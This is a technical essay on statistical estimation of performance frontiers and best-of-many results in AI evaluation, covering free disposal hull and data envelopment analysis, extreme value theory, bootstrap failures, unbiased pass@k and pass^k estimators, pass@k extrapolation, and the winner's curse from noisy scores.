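The free disposal hull assumes that the best attainable performance never falls when inputs rise. At each level of input, its estimate is the highest score among all points that used that much input or less. Deprins, Simar and Tulkens introduced it in their study of post offices, and its name refers to a firm's freedom to discard surplus input. Data envelopment analysis also assumes convexity, which means that any mixture of two attainable combinations of input and output is attainable too. With one input and one score, the frontier can then flatten as input rises but never steepen. In the software manual *Nonparametric Boundary Regression*, Daouia, Laurent and Noh describe the free disposal hull as the lowest rising staircase that covers all the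 points, and data envelopment analysis as the lowest concave curve that covers the staircase.

Suppose five models used 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 units of compute and scored 20, 40, 44, 60 and 54.

| Compute | Observed score | Free disposal hull | Data envelopment analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | no model | 40 | 45 |
| 4 | 44 | 44 | 50 |
| 5 | no model | 44 | 55 |
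| 6 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 8 | 54 | 60 | 60 |

At 8 units both estimates stay at 60, because a model with less compute already reached that score. The estimates differ between 2 and 6 units, where data envelopment analysis draws a straight line from 40 to 60 and passes above the model that scored 44.

If scores are exact and the assumptions hold, neither the staircase nor the straight-line estimate can be above the true frontier. Each step of the staircase is the score of a real model, so it was attainable with that model's compute and is still attainable with more. Each point on a straight line between two models is a mixture of attainable results, so it is also attainable under the convexity assumption. Both estimates fall short of the frontier because the best observed models do.

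Convexity is the riskier assumption. If the true frontier stays at 44 until compute reaches 6 units and then jumps to 60, data envelopment analysis is 11 points too high at 5 units, even with exact scores. In their survey *Nonparametric Models of Production*, Simar and Wilson (2026) cite several studies whose data did not support convexity, and they warn that data envelopment analysis does not converge to the true frontier when convexity fails. Putting compute on a logarithmic scale also changes which frontiers count as convex, but it does not change the free disposal hull's estimate at any level of compute.

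### More inputs and outputs

Let p be the number of inputs and q the number of outputs. Simar and Wilson give the rates at which the two estimators approach the frontier as the number of points n grows:

free disposal hull: n^(−1/(p+q)); data envelopment analysis: n^(−2/(p+q+1)).

Both rates require independent points, exact measurements, a smooth frontier and a density of points that stays above zero right up to the frontier. Data envelopment analysis also requires convexity. Its rate improves to n^(−2/(p+q)) if output is proportional to input (constant returns to scale).

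The exponents come from the size of the region that must contain no models for the estimate to be wrong by a given amount. With one input and one score, the free disposal hull falls more than t short at a given level of compute only if no model with that much compute or less scored within t of the frontier there. Such models would lie in a small triangle whose height and width are both proportional to t. Halving t divides the triangle's area by four, so it takes four times as many points to make the smaller triangle as likely to contain one. Each additional input or output adds another dimension in which a point must be close to be useful. In five dimensions, halving the error takes 2^5, or 32, times as many points. Data envelopment analysis can use points on both sides of the target, and the region where those points must fall is a wide, shallow cap under the curve, so halving its error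 in five dimensions takes only 8 times as many.

| Inputs plus outputs | Free disposal hull, 1,000 points | Data envelopment analysis, 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 0.35 |

These figures are error scales. The actual error is the scale multiplied by a constant that depends on the data, so 0.25 does not mean 25 percentage points. Figures in the same column can still be usefully compared if their constants are similar. According to Simar and Wilson, the free disposal hull with 1,000 points in five dimensions is about as precise as a correctly specified formula with a few unknown parameters fitted to 16 points. With 12 or more dimensions, they consider the rates too slow for meaningful results even with hundreds of observations.

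Analysts often want an average over many units, such as models' average distance from the frontier for their compute. Because the estimated frontier is too low, models look closer to the frontier than they are. Kneip, Simar and Wilson (2015), in *When Bias Kills the Variance*, prove that the usual confidence intervals for such averages fail in all but the lowest dimensions. The random error of the average shrinks like 1/√n, but the bias shrinks only at the rate of the frontier estimator. For the free disposal hull, the rates are equal in two dimensions, and in three or more the bias grows relative to the random error. The staircase had the same problem when the analyst averaged neighbouring maxima.

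Kneip and colleagues estimate the bias by splitting the sample at random into halves, repeating the estimate on each half and comparing the results with the full-sample estimate. Unlike Girard and Jacob's correction, theirs does not depend on the lowest points. If the bias shrinks like n^(−κ), halving the sample multiplies it by 2^κ. The difference between the half-sample and full-sample estimates is therefore 2^κ − 1 times the full-sample bias, so dividing the difference by 2^κ − 1 gives that bias. For the free disposal hull, this means multiplying the difference by 2.4 in two dimensions and by 6.7 in five, which also multiplies any random error in it. Too much bias still remains in high dimensions, so they then average over a small random subset of units (15 out of 1,000 in five dimensions), which widens the interval enough that the remaining bias no longer matters.

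Reducing the number of dimensions is often more practical. *Dimension reduction in nonparametric models of production* (Wilson, 2018) proposes three diagnostics for when this is likely to help. The usual method replaces several highly correlated inputs or outputs with one weighted combination. Scores on related benchmarks tend to rise together, so three such benchmarks might be combined into one index. But the frontier of that index describes general performance, and a model that is exceptional on only one of the three benchmarks may be far from it.

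### When top results are rare

The effect of rarity is easiest to calculate without any input. Suppose scores span a range of length 1, and the chance that a result lands within distance t of the edge is t^γ, where γ is the tail exponent. By the same reasoning as for evenly spread results, the highest of n independent results is more than t below the edge with probability

(1 − t^γ)^n ≈ e^(−n·t^γ).

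Integrating over t gives the average shortfall:

shortfall ≈ Γ(1 + 1/γ) × n^(−1/γ).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The gamma factor is between 0.88 and 1 for any γ of at least 1, so the shortfall depends almost entirely on n^(−1/γ).

| Tail exponent (γ) | Shortfall after 1,000 draws | Shortfall after 16,000 draws | Draws needed to halve the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
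| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 2 times as many |
| 2 | 0.028 | 0.007 | 4 times as many |
| 3 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 8 times as many |
| 4 | 0.161 | 0.081 | 16 times as many |

The best of 1,000 draws almost reaches the edge when γ = 1, as in an even spread, but falls short by 16% of the range when γ = 4.

The exponent γ is large when a result near the edge requires several factors to be favorable at once. Suppose the edge is at 60%, and four independent factors, such as the prompt, the tools, the sampling settings and the time limit, can each lower the score by 0 to 15 points, with all losses equally likely. A result comes within t of the edge only if the four losses add up to less than t. For t up to 15 points, that has probability (t/15)^4/24, so γ is 4. The highest of 1,000 random set-ups averages about 54.6%. If a single factor could lower the score by 0 to 60 points instead, the highest would average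 59.9%. Testers who improve one factor at a time can do much better than random draws, but the formula does not apply to their results because they are not a random sample.

Dimensions act on the free disposal hull through the same formula. In the triangle argument, the chance that a point lands in the useful region is proportional to t², so estimating a frontier with one input and one score is like estimating an edge with γ = 2. Daouia, Florens and Simar (2010), in *Frontier estimation and extreme value theory*, give the general rule for p inputs and one output. If the density of points near the frontier is proportional to the distance from it raised to the power β, then

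γ = p + 1 + β.

A density that stays positive up to the frontier has β = 0, and one that falls steadily to zero there has β = 1. Three inputs with β = 0 give γ = 4, as does one input with β = 2.

They tested their estimators on 2,000 simulated samples, each with 5,000 points spread evenly under the line y = x between 0 and 1. Here γ is 2 and a point's chance of landing in the useful region is exactly t², so the formula predicts a shortfall of 0.886/√5,000, or 0.0125. The free disposal hull fell short by 0.0126 to 0.0127 at the three positions they report.

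### Tails with and without an edge

The power rule assumes that the distribution has an edge. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, also covers distributions without one. It sorts tails into three types by how the maximum behaves as the sample grows.

In the Weibull type, results follow the power rule, exactly or nearly, and the maximum approaches a finite edge. In the Fréchet type, the chance of exceeding a value y falls only like a power of y, so there is no edge and the maximum keeps growing by large steps. The Gumbel type lies between them and includes the normal and exponential distributions, which have no edge. It also includes some distributions that have an edge but whose top results are rarer than under any power rule. For example, if the chance of landing within t of the edge is e^(1−1/t), the shortfall is about 0.12 after 1,000 draws and still about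 0.065 after a million.

The extreme value index is a single number that is negative for the Weibull type, zero for the Gumbel type and positive for the Fréchet type. For the Weibull type it equals −1/γ, so γ = 4 gives −0.25 and γ = 50 gives −0.02. In any realistic sample, a distribution with a finite edge but very rare top results therefore looks almost the same as one with no edge.

Measures such as the length of the longest task a model can complete have no built-in limit, unlike benchmark accuracy. Some risk scores that safety testers extrapolate to rarer queries also have no built-in limit.

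Researchers on human ageing have argued about this question, with far better data than AI evaluators have. Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021), in *Is there a cap on longevity?*, reanalysed the lifetimes of extremely old people and found that remaining lifetime after age 109 follows an exponential distribution, which has no upper limit. Their point estimates typically gave no limit to human life, and the lower ends of their 95% confidence intervals for the limit were around 130 years, well above the longest reliably recorded lifetime. Milholland, Dong and Vijg (2018), in *The shortness of human life constitutes its limit*, had already argued for a limit, on the grounds that a life much longer than 120 years is so improbable that it makes no practical difference whether the probability is zero or tiny.

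The two positions are partly answers to different questions. The first is about the edge, and the second is about the longest life likely to occur in a population of realistic size, which is close to a best-of-m target. An evaluator who needs only the second kind of answer can avoid most of the difficulty of extrapolating.

### Extrapolating to the edge

An analyst who does need the edge has to estimate γ from the top results. *On Estimating the Endpoint of a Distribution* (Hall, 1982) improved on estimators that used a fixed number of top results by using more of them as the sample grows. Daouia and colleagues apply this idea to frontiers. For a given level of input, they take all points at or below it, rank them by output and choose a number k. One of their two methods, adapted from James Pickands, compares the outputs ranked k, 2k and 4k from the top.

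Under the power rule, the distance from the edge down to the result ranked k is roughly proportional to k^(1/γ). Doubling the rank multiplies this distance by 2^(1/γ). The gap between ranks 2k and 4k should therefore be 2^(1/γ) times the gap between ranks k and 2k. The ratio of the two gaps, r, gives an estimate of γ, and the edge follows:

γ = ln 2 / ln r, and edge = result ranked k + (gap between ranks k and 2k)/(r − 1).

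Suppose the 25th-highest score is 50% and the 50th-highest is 47%. The estimate then depends on the 100th-highest score.

| 100th-highest score | Ratio of gaps (r) | Estimated γ | Estimated edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 1.67 | 1.4 | 54.5% |
| 43% | 1.33 | 2.4 | 59% |
| 43.5% | 1.17 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 44% | 1.00 | infinite | none |

Changing a score far below the edge by two points moves the estimate from 54.5% to no limit. The estimate in the first row could also be clearly too low. If the best run in the sample scored 56%, that score would already be above the estimated edge.

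A raw maximum of exact scores can only be too low, so a reader knows to adjust it upwards. An extrapolated edge can be too low, too high or even infinite.

The table shows how much this matters in simulations by Daouia and colleagues. The results are for the right-hand end of the line, where the true frontier is 1 and all 5,000 points contribute. The "moment" method estimates γ from the average and the average square of the logarithmic distances among the top results, instead of from three ranks. The ranges come from using different numbers of top results.

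| Estimate | Average error | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Free disposal hull | −0.013 | 0.014 |
| Extrapolation with γ known | 0.0002 to 0.0009 | 0.017 |
| Extrapolation from three ranks | 0.009 to 0.011 | 0.07 to 0.08 |
| Extrapolation by the moment method | −0.147 to 0.001 | 0.02 to 0.15 |

When the analyst knows γ, extrapolation removes almost all the bias and raises the typical error only slightly. The 95% intervals contain the true frontier in 94% to 96% of samples. When the analyst has to estimate γ, the typical error of the three-rank method is about five times that of the plain maximum, even with 5,000 points. The moment method does better if it uses only the top 50 to 200 results. With 2,000, ordinary results dominate the fit, and the estimate is too low by more than ten times the shortfall it was meant to correct. The moment method's 95% intervals contain the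 true frontier in at most 85% of samples, and in none when it uses 2,000 results.

The three-rank method is too inaccurate to use on smaller samples. At a position where about 312 points contribute and the true frontier is 0.25, its typical error was at least 0.34 for every number of top results that Daouia and colleagues list, which is more than the frontier itself. With γ known, the typical error there was 0.017. They recommend the three-rank method only above about 1,000 points. For real data, they advise computing the edge with both estimates of γ and checking that the answers agree. Agreement is reassuring, but both methods rely on the same top results and the same power rule, so they can be wrong together.

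Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that the density is positive at the frontier, which fixes γ at p + 1. *A Bias-Corrected Nonparametric Envelopment Estimator of Frontiers* (Bădin and Simar, 2009) corrects the free disposal hull with a formula from extreme value theory, which reduced both bias and mean squared error in simulations. AI evaluators have no comparable convention. A wrong value of γ gives a stable but incorrect estimate of the frontier, and evaluators cannot detect the mistake from the interval around it.

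*A general estimator for the right endpoint* (2014) proposes one estimator for both the Weibull type and those Gumbel-type distributions that have an edge, so the analyst doesn't have to decide which type applies. The analyst still has to assume that the edge is finite. The paper applies the estimator to the ages of the oldest women on record, although it is disputed whether human lifespans have a finite edge.

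Daouia and colleagues also tried their method on real data from French post offices in 1994, with labour as the input and the volume of delivered mail as the output. They used the 4,000 smallest of the 9,521 offices. A few extreme offices determined the free disposal hull. Deleting four of them changed the hull drastically but hardly moved the extrapolated frontier.

They count this as an advantage, and it is one if the four offices are recording errors. But if the records are right, such output is attainable, and a frontier that barely responds to those offices makes too little use of the best evidence available. The same choice arises when one run of a model scores far above the rest. If testers can confirm the score, for example by checking each answer and repeating the run, they should trust it over a smooth extrapolation.

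### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

Researchers often measure the uncertainty of an estimate with the bootstrap. They treat their sample as the whole population, draw many new samples of the same size from it with replacement, and see how much the estimate varies. This works well for averages but fails for a maximum, because no resample can contain a result higher than the observed maximum, and most resamples contain that maximum.

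With 100 runs, the chance that a resample includes the best run is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The bootstrap gap is then exactly zero, although the real gap between the best run and the edge is almost never zero. For 100 results spread evenly from 0 to 60%, the bootstrap estimate of the average shortfall is 0.34 points, compared with a true value of 0.59. The error is worse when top results are rare, because the top few results are then close to one another compared with their distance from the edge. At γ = 4, the bootstrap estimate is only about 12% of the true shortfall in a large sample. After 1,000 draws, it would be about 0.02 instead of 0.16.

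A larger sample does not fix this failure of the bootstrap. Bickel and Freedman (1981), in *Some asymptotic theory for the bootstrap*, gave the original example. Bickel, Gotze and van Zwet (1997), in *Resampling Fewer Than n Observations*, analyse a version of it and show that the bootstrap estimate does not converge to the true distribution of the gap. However large the sample, the estimate still depends on how the few most extreme points are spaced. They find the same failure for maxima of all three tail types. However, Loh (1984), in *Estimating an Endpoint of a Distribution with Resampling Methods*, showed that resampling can produce valid confidence intervals for an endpoint in some situations.

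The standard fix is to draw smaller resamples of m results from the sample of n, with m large but much smaller than n. Few resamples then include the best result (about 1% when m = 100 and n = 10,000). The maximum of the full sample can reasonably stand in for the edge, because it is much closer to the edge than the maximum of 100 results typically is. Bickel and colleagues show that this method works for extremes whether the analyst draws with or without replacement. It is somewhat less precise than the ordinary bootstrap in problems where the ordinary bootstrap works.

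The gap estimated from the smaller resamples applies to m = 100 results, so the analyst has to scale it down for n = 10,000. Under the power rule the factor is (m/n)^(1/γ), which is 0.01 for γ = 1 and 0.32 for γ = 4. An analyst who assumes γ = 1 when it is actually 4 will report an uncertainty about 32 times too small. Simar and Wilson report that the choice of m is critical for reliable intervals in frontier estimation, and they describe how to choose it from the data.

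Another repair smooths the data before resampling, so that resamples can include values that weren't in the original sample. Bickel and colleagues confirm that this works when the density at the edge is positive and the amount of smoothing shrinks at a suitable rate as the sample grows. For tails in general, they note that the smoothed data would need a tail of the right shape, and that it is not obvious how to achieve this. For data envelopment analysis, one proven version smooths both the distribution of the points and the estimated frontier, a computing task that Simar and Wilson describe as formidable.

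When the target is the best of m draws with m fixed in advance, the ordinary bootstrap works, as Simar and Wilson explain, so none of these repairs is necessary.

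## Estimating the best of many attempts

Evaluators who have made at least m attempts can estimate the expected highest of m results without extrapolating the tail of the distribution. Economists, machine-learning researchers and the makers of coding benchmarks each estimate this quantity under a different name.

### One quantity under three names

Let F(y) be the chance that a single result is at most y. All m independent results are at most y with probability F(y)^m, so for scores of zero or more

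expected maximum of m draws = ∫ (1 − F(y)^m) dy, from y = 0 upwards.

For scores spread evenly from 0 to 60%, this gives 60% × m/(m + 1), as in the example of 100 prompts.

Cazals, Florens and Simar (2001), in *Nonparametric Frontier Estimation*, use the same integral to define the order-m frontier. For a given level of input, this frontier is the expected highest output among m firms drawn at random from those that use that much input or less. It approaches the true frontier as m grows. They wanted a robust measure, and because the order-m frontier leaves some points outside, a single faulty record moves it less than it moves the free disposal hull.

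With m fixed, the error of the estimate also shrinks like 1/√n however many inputs and outputs there are, while the free disposal hull's error in five dimensions shrinks only like n^(−1/5). Cazals and colleagues applied the cost version, which estimates an expected minimum, to about 10,000 French post offices. With m = 30, 27% of the offices had lower labour costs than the estimated frontier. At m = 50 the share was roughly 10%, and it stayed stable as m rose further. They advise closely examining the offices that remain below the frontier, since their records could be wrong.

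If m grows quickly with the sample size n, the order-m estimate behaves like the free disposal hull and has the same shortfall. In *Regularization of Nonparametric Frontier Estimators*, Daouia, Florens and Simar let m grow more slowly than the cube root of n, which keeps the errors normally distributed, and then add the remaining distance to the frontier. For 8,000 points the cube root is only 20, so this correction is large, and it depends on an estimate of the tail exponent.

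In machine learning, the draws are training runs. Researchers train a model many times with different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and usually report only the best run. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) propose reporting expected validation performance, which is the expected best score for every number of runs up to the number actually made. They ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a convolutional neural network, on a task that sorts sentences into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected best score with fewer than 10 trials, and the neural network overtook it with more. The method assumes that researchers choose the settings at random, because settings tuned by hand are not independent draws.

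For pass/fail results, a success scores 1 and a failure 0. The maximum of k such scores is 1 if at least one attempt succeeds, so its expected value is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is pass@k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) describe pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* as the score of the best of k samples, chosen by an oracle that knows the tests.

On a benchmark, pass@k takes the best attempt at each problem separately and then averages over problems. This is different from the best of k runs of the whole benchmark. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 problems, the best of 100 full runs averages about 62%, but pass@100 is practically 100%.

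### Estimating pass@k from the attempts made

Suppose a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them succeed. For any k up to n, the unbiased estimate of pass@k is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain no success. Every such group is itself a genuine set of k independent attempts, so the average over all groups has the right expected value. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only failures, and the estimate of pass@5 is 0.78. Chen and colleagues applied the formula to HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with 200 attempts per problem and k up to 100.

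A tempting shortcut is to put the observed success rate into the definition, which gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. In the example this is 0.67. The shortcut always errs low on average, for a reason that also explains why the ordinary bootstrap fails for maxima. It computes the chance of at least one success when drawing k results from the n *with* replacement, so it can draw the same failure twice. The chance of drawing only failures is then a product of k equal factors, (n − c)/n. Without replacement, the factors are

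(n − c)/n, (n − c − 1)/(n − 1), (n − c − 2)/(n − 2), and so on.

None of these exceeds (n − c)/n, because drawing a failure lowers the share of failures among the remaining results. So the shortcut's estimate is never above the unbiased one, and it is lower whenever k is at least 2 and the attempts include both successes and failures. The unbiased estimate averages exactly pass@k, so the shortcut averages less.

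The bias can be large. With a true success rate of 0.1 and n = k = 10, pass@10 is 0.65 but the shortcut averages 0.49. With 200 attempts instead of 10, the bias at k = 10 falls to about 0.009.

An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate on a single problem. When n = k = 10, there is only one group of ten, so the unbiased formula returns 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. Its typical error on one problem is 0.48, against 0.41 for the shortcut. On a benchmark of 164 such problems, the unbiased formula is more accurate because random errors largely cancel in the average while the shortcut's bias remains. The typical error is then about 0.04 for the unbiased formula and 0.16 for the shortcut.

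The result also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Raising the temperature makes individual samples worse but more varied, and variety helps when only one of the hundred has to work. A test that uses the best temperature for single attempts will therefore understate what many attempts can achieve.

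### Bias against variance

Averaging over groups also works for continuous scores. If the analyst ranks n results from lowest to highest, the result ranked i is the best of its group in C(i − 1, m − 1) of the C(n, m) possible groups of m. The unbiased estimate of the expected maximum is the sum of the results, each weighted by the fraction of groups in which it is the best. When scores are only 0 or 1, this estimate reduces to the pass@k formula.

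Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared three such estimators in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*. The first is the unbiased estimator. The second, their own from *Show Your Work*, draws with replacement, like the shortcut for pass@k. The third, which they built for the comparison, counts unordered selections that allow repeats, and they proved that its downward bias is at least as large as the second's.

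Dodge and colleagues first simulated samples of 30 scores from a roughly normal distribution centred on 0.6. The unbiased estimator had the highest variance, the new one had the lowest variance and the largest bias, and the one based on drawing with replacement had the smallest mean squared error. They then ran 100 hyperparameter trials for each of two text classifiers, a convolutional network and a simpler linear model. On the full data, all three estimators gave the convolutional network the higher best score. They repeatedly drew samples of 15 to 30 trials per model and compared the estimated best scores. The unbiased estimator ranked the wrong model higher more often than the other two did, and Dodge and colleagues recommend drawing with replacement.

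In that second test, the number of draws in the target equalled the sample size. The unbiased estimate is then the highest observed score, so a single lucky trial can decide the comparison. Drawing with replacement gives the top result only about 64% of the weight and spreads the rest over the results just below it, which makes the estimate steadier but biases it downward. The bias probably did little harm because it lowered both models' estimates. It would not cancel if an evaluator compared one model with a fixed danger threshold, and an estimate that is too low could make the model look safe. In that case, collecting several times more attempts than the target requires is better because it reduces the variance without adding bias.

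### Predicting more attempts than the test made

With only ten attempts per problem, none of these formulas can estimate pass@1,000 without extrapolation. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) examines how to extrapolate from a small number of attempts.

The most common method is to estimate pass@k for each small k, plot its logarithm against the logarithm of k, and extend a straight line. Kazdan and colleagues object that ordinary regression assumes the points are independent and have equal variance, but these points all come from the same attempts and have different variances. The line can also rise past 100%, which it often did in their tests. Even where a power law holds for large k, it may not be visible at small k. Suppose the share of unsolved problems is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. The first term is larger at small k, and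 the share falls from 100% at k = 1 to 17% at k = 10. If every tenfold increase in k reduced the share by the same factor, 0.5% would be unsolved at k = 1,000, but the true figure is 5.1%, nearly all of it from the second term.

Kazdan and colleagues also criticise an earlier method by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, which estimates each problem's success rate, sorts the rates into bins and fits a beta distribution to the bins. The beta distribution is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. The earlier method puts too much weight near zero and so underestimates pass@k when k is large. It also allows the maximum success rate to be below 1, and estimates that maximum by slightly raising the highest observed rate. Kazdan and colleagues point out that this correction is justified for draws from a uniform distribution but not for draws from a beta distribution.

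Their replacement fits a beta-binomial model directly to the counts of successes and attempts. The model treats each problem's true success rate as a draw from the beta distribution, and its number of successes as a binomial draw given that rate. A problem with no successes in ten attempts is therefore estimated to have a low rate rather than a rate of zero. The predicted pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution. For large k, the predicted share of unsolved problems falls like k^(−α), so the forecast depends almost entirely on how many problems have success rates close to zero.

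For that reason they also divide the attempts unevenly among problems. Each new attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the problem with the fewest attempts. To support this, they calculate that, for a simpler estimator, the ideal number of attempts at a problem with success rate p is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)), which peaks at p = 1/(2k). For k = 1,000, a problem with a success rate of 0.05% should get about 3,000 times as many attempts as one with a rate of 1%, which a thousand attempts would almost certainly solve anyway.

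They tested the methods on programming problems, competition mathematics and efforts to make models comply with harmful requests, using existing records of 10,000 attempts per problem as the true answer. Their predictions were the closest across models and datasets, and for some models their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. They could not easily tell how much of the gain on real data came from the uneven sampling, but a simulation separates the two changes. In it, the methods had to predict pass@1,000 from a total of 256 attempts at 64 problems, with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1.

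| Fitting method | Typical error, equal attempts per problem | Typical error, more attempts at hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Beta distribution fitted to bins | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Beta-binomial | 0.004 | 0.002 |

This is an easy test for the beta-binomial because an even spread is a beta distribution. Always estimating 1 would also have done well, since the average pass@1,000 under an even spread is 0.999. The binned method's error of 0.17 is still a serious failure.

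Real benchmarks need not follow a beta distribution, and a few attempts per problem may not reveal the difference. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, half of them easy, and the hard half is either impossible or has a success rate of one in a thousand on each problem. Pass@1,000 is about 50% in the first case and 82% in the second. With ten attempts per problem, the second benchmark has a 61% chance of showing no success on any hard problem, which would make its results look just like the first's. Any forecast from such data comes from the assumed distribution. The basic beta-binomial model assigns no problem a rate of exactly zero, so it predicts that enough attempts would solve every problem. Kazdan and colleagues also tried a version that allows some problems to be impossible.

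The method assumes that attempts are independent and that each problem's success rate is fixed, so it does not apply to agents that learn from their failures or attackers who adapt their prompts. The records cannot be used to measure success rates below about one in 10,000, and Kazdan and colleagues note that frontier laboratories need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts.

### Recognising the right answer

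Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts is correct, but a user benefits only if something picks out a correct one. One of the models that Chen and colleagues tested solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it produced at least one correct program for 77.5%. When they chose the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, without running the tests, the share solved rose from 37.7% to only 44.5%, about a sixth of the possible gain.

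An imperfect checker puts a ceiling on what further attempts can achieve. Suppose it accepts every right answer and also a fraction f of wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. The chance that this answer is right is

p/(p + (1 − p)f).

With p at one in a thousand and f at 1%, this is 9% for any k, while pass@k approaches 100% as k grows. Large values of k are therefore informative where checking is reliable, as with formal proofs or an attack whose success is obvious to the attacker, but much less informative for open-ended advice.

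The sharpest dispute over what results at large k mean concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them at large k. Yue, Chen and colleagues concluded that the training had made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach, without extending the range of problems they could solve.

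The curves can cross if, for example, a base model solves each problem 5% of the time, and training raises the rate to 90% on 60% of the problems but lowers it to zero on the rest. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 54%, but the base model has the higher pass@k from k = 18 onwards. At k = 100, its pass@k is 99%, compared with 60% for the trained model.

One reply is that some of the base model's successes are lucky. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the final answer were correct, with another language model grading the reasoning. By this measure, the trained model kept its lead at large k on competition mathematics. The objection is weaker for programming problems, because unit tests make lucky guesses unlikely and Yue and colleagues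 saw the base model catch up there too. Another reply, from Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) in *ProRL*, is that the training had been too short. After longer training on more varied tasks, their model solved some problems on which the base model had failed in every attempt.

A base model that fails a thousand times in a row could still have a success rate of 0.3%, so repeated failure does not prove that it can never succeed. But if training raises the rate from below that level to 50%, the change matters to anyone who cannot make thousands of attempts or check the results. The disagreement is partly about whether "capability" means a nonzero chance of success or a usable one, which cannot be resolved by measuring pass@k. The findings do show that the ranking of two models can depend on k.

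### When every attempt has to succeed

Many uses require the model to be right every time. The measure for these is pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. For independent attempts it equals p^k, which is the expected *minimum* of k pass/fail scores. At a success rate of 97%, at least one of four attempts succeeds almost always, but all four succeed only 88.5% of the time. Substituting the observed rate c/n for p in p^k overestimates pass^k on average, for the same reason that the matching shortcut underestimates pass@k. With four attempts and a true rate of 97%, the estimate averages 92% instead of 88.5%. Using both shortcuts therefore makes the gap between a model's best and worst performance look smaller than it is.

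Models with the same single-attempt accuracy can have different gaps between pass@k and pass^k. If a model always solves 97% of the problems and never solves the other 3%, then pass@1, pass@4 and pass^4 are all 97%. If it has a 97% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, pass@4 is almost 100% and pass^4 is 88.5%. A wide gap therefore means the model often fails at problems it can solve.

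Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this gap on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants and tested whether 18 models succeeded consistently across repeated attempts and variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, and all five reached 100% on the family version of pass@4. They averaged 85.8% on the family version of pass^4, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, so models that look almost identical by their best attempts can differ greatly in reliability.

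Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models made an error on it in four attempts, so reliability on ordinary simple questions is probably higher than these scores suggest. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason longer before answering helped far less there than on text and symbolic tasks.

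## How measurement noise pushes the maximum upward

The maximum cannot exceed the edge if every score is exact, but it can when scores are noisy, because picking the highest score favours results with positive errors. This upward bias works against the downward bias from having a small number of draws.

Suppose 20 models each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, and each takes a 100-question test once. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent normal errors averages 1.87 standard errors, so the top observed score averages about 59%, even though every model's true accuracy is 50%. On 100 new questions, the top-scoring model would average 50%. This effect is called the winner's curse, after auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

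For L models with the same true score, each averaged over G runs, Fowler and colleagues give the approximation

excess ≈ σ√(2 log L / G),

where σ is the standard deviation of a single run and the logarithm is natural. Four times as many runs halve the excess, while adding models raises it slowly. The formula describes this pattern well but overstates the size for realistic numbers of models. In the example, it gives 12.2 points instead of 9.3.

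Repeated runs average out only the randomness in a model's answers. If a model always solves the same half of the questions, every run gives the same score, and only new questions can reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions.

### When the two errors cancel

Suppose again that testers draw prompts at random from a pool whose true expected scores are spread evenly from 0 to 60%. This time each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points, which is about what a 100-question test would give for prompts near the top of that range.

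| Prompts tested | Average error of the maximum, exact scores | Average error of the maximum, noisy scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 points too low | 3.8 points too low |
| 20 | 2.9 points too low | 0.2 points too low |
| 100 | 0.6 points too low | 5.2 points too high |
| 1,000 | 0.1 points too low | 10.3 points too high |

With 20 prompts, the two errors almost cancel by coincidence. If the testers used 400 questions per prompt instead of 100, the noise would halve and the maximum would be about 2 points too low, so more precise scores would make this estimate worse. When scores are noisy, testing more prompts eventually pushes the maximum above the edge, and the error then keeps growing as prompts are added.

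### Why no general correction exists

Testers cannot simply subtract the excess, because its size depends on how close the true scores are. It is 9.3 points when all 20 models have the same true score. If one model truly scores 50% and the rest score 20%, the best model almost always gets the highest measured score, and the excess is practically zero.

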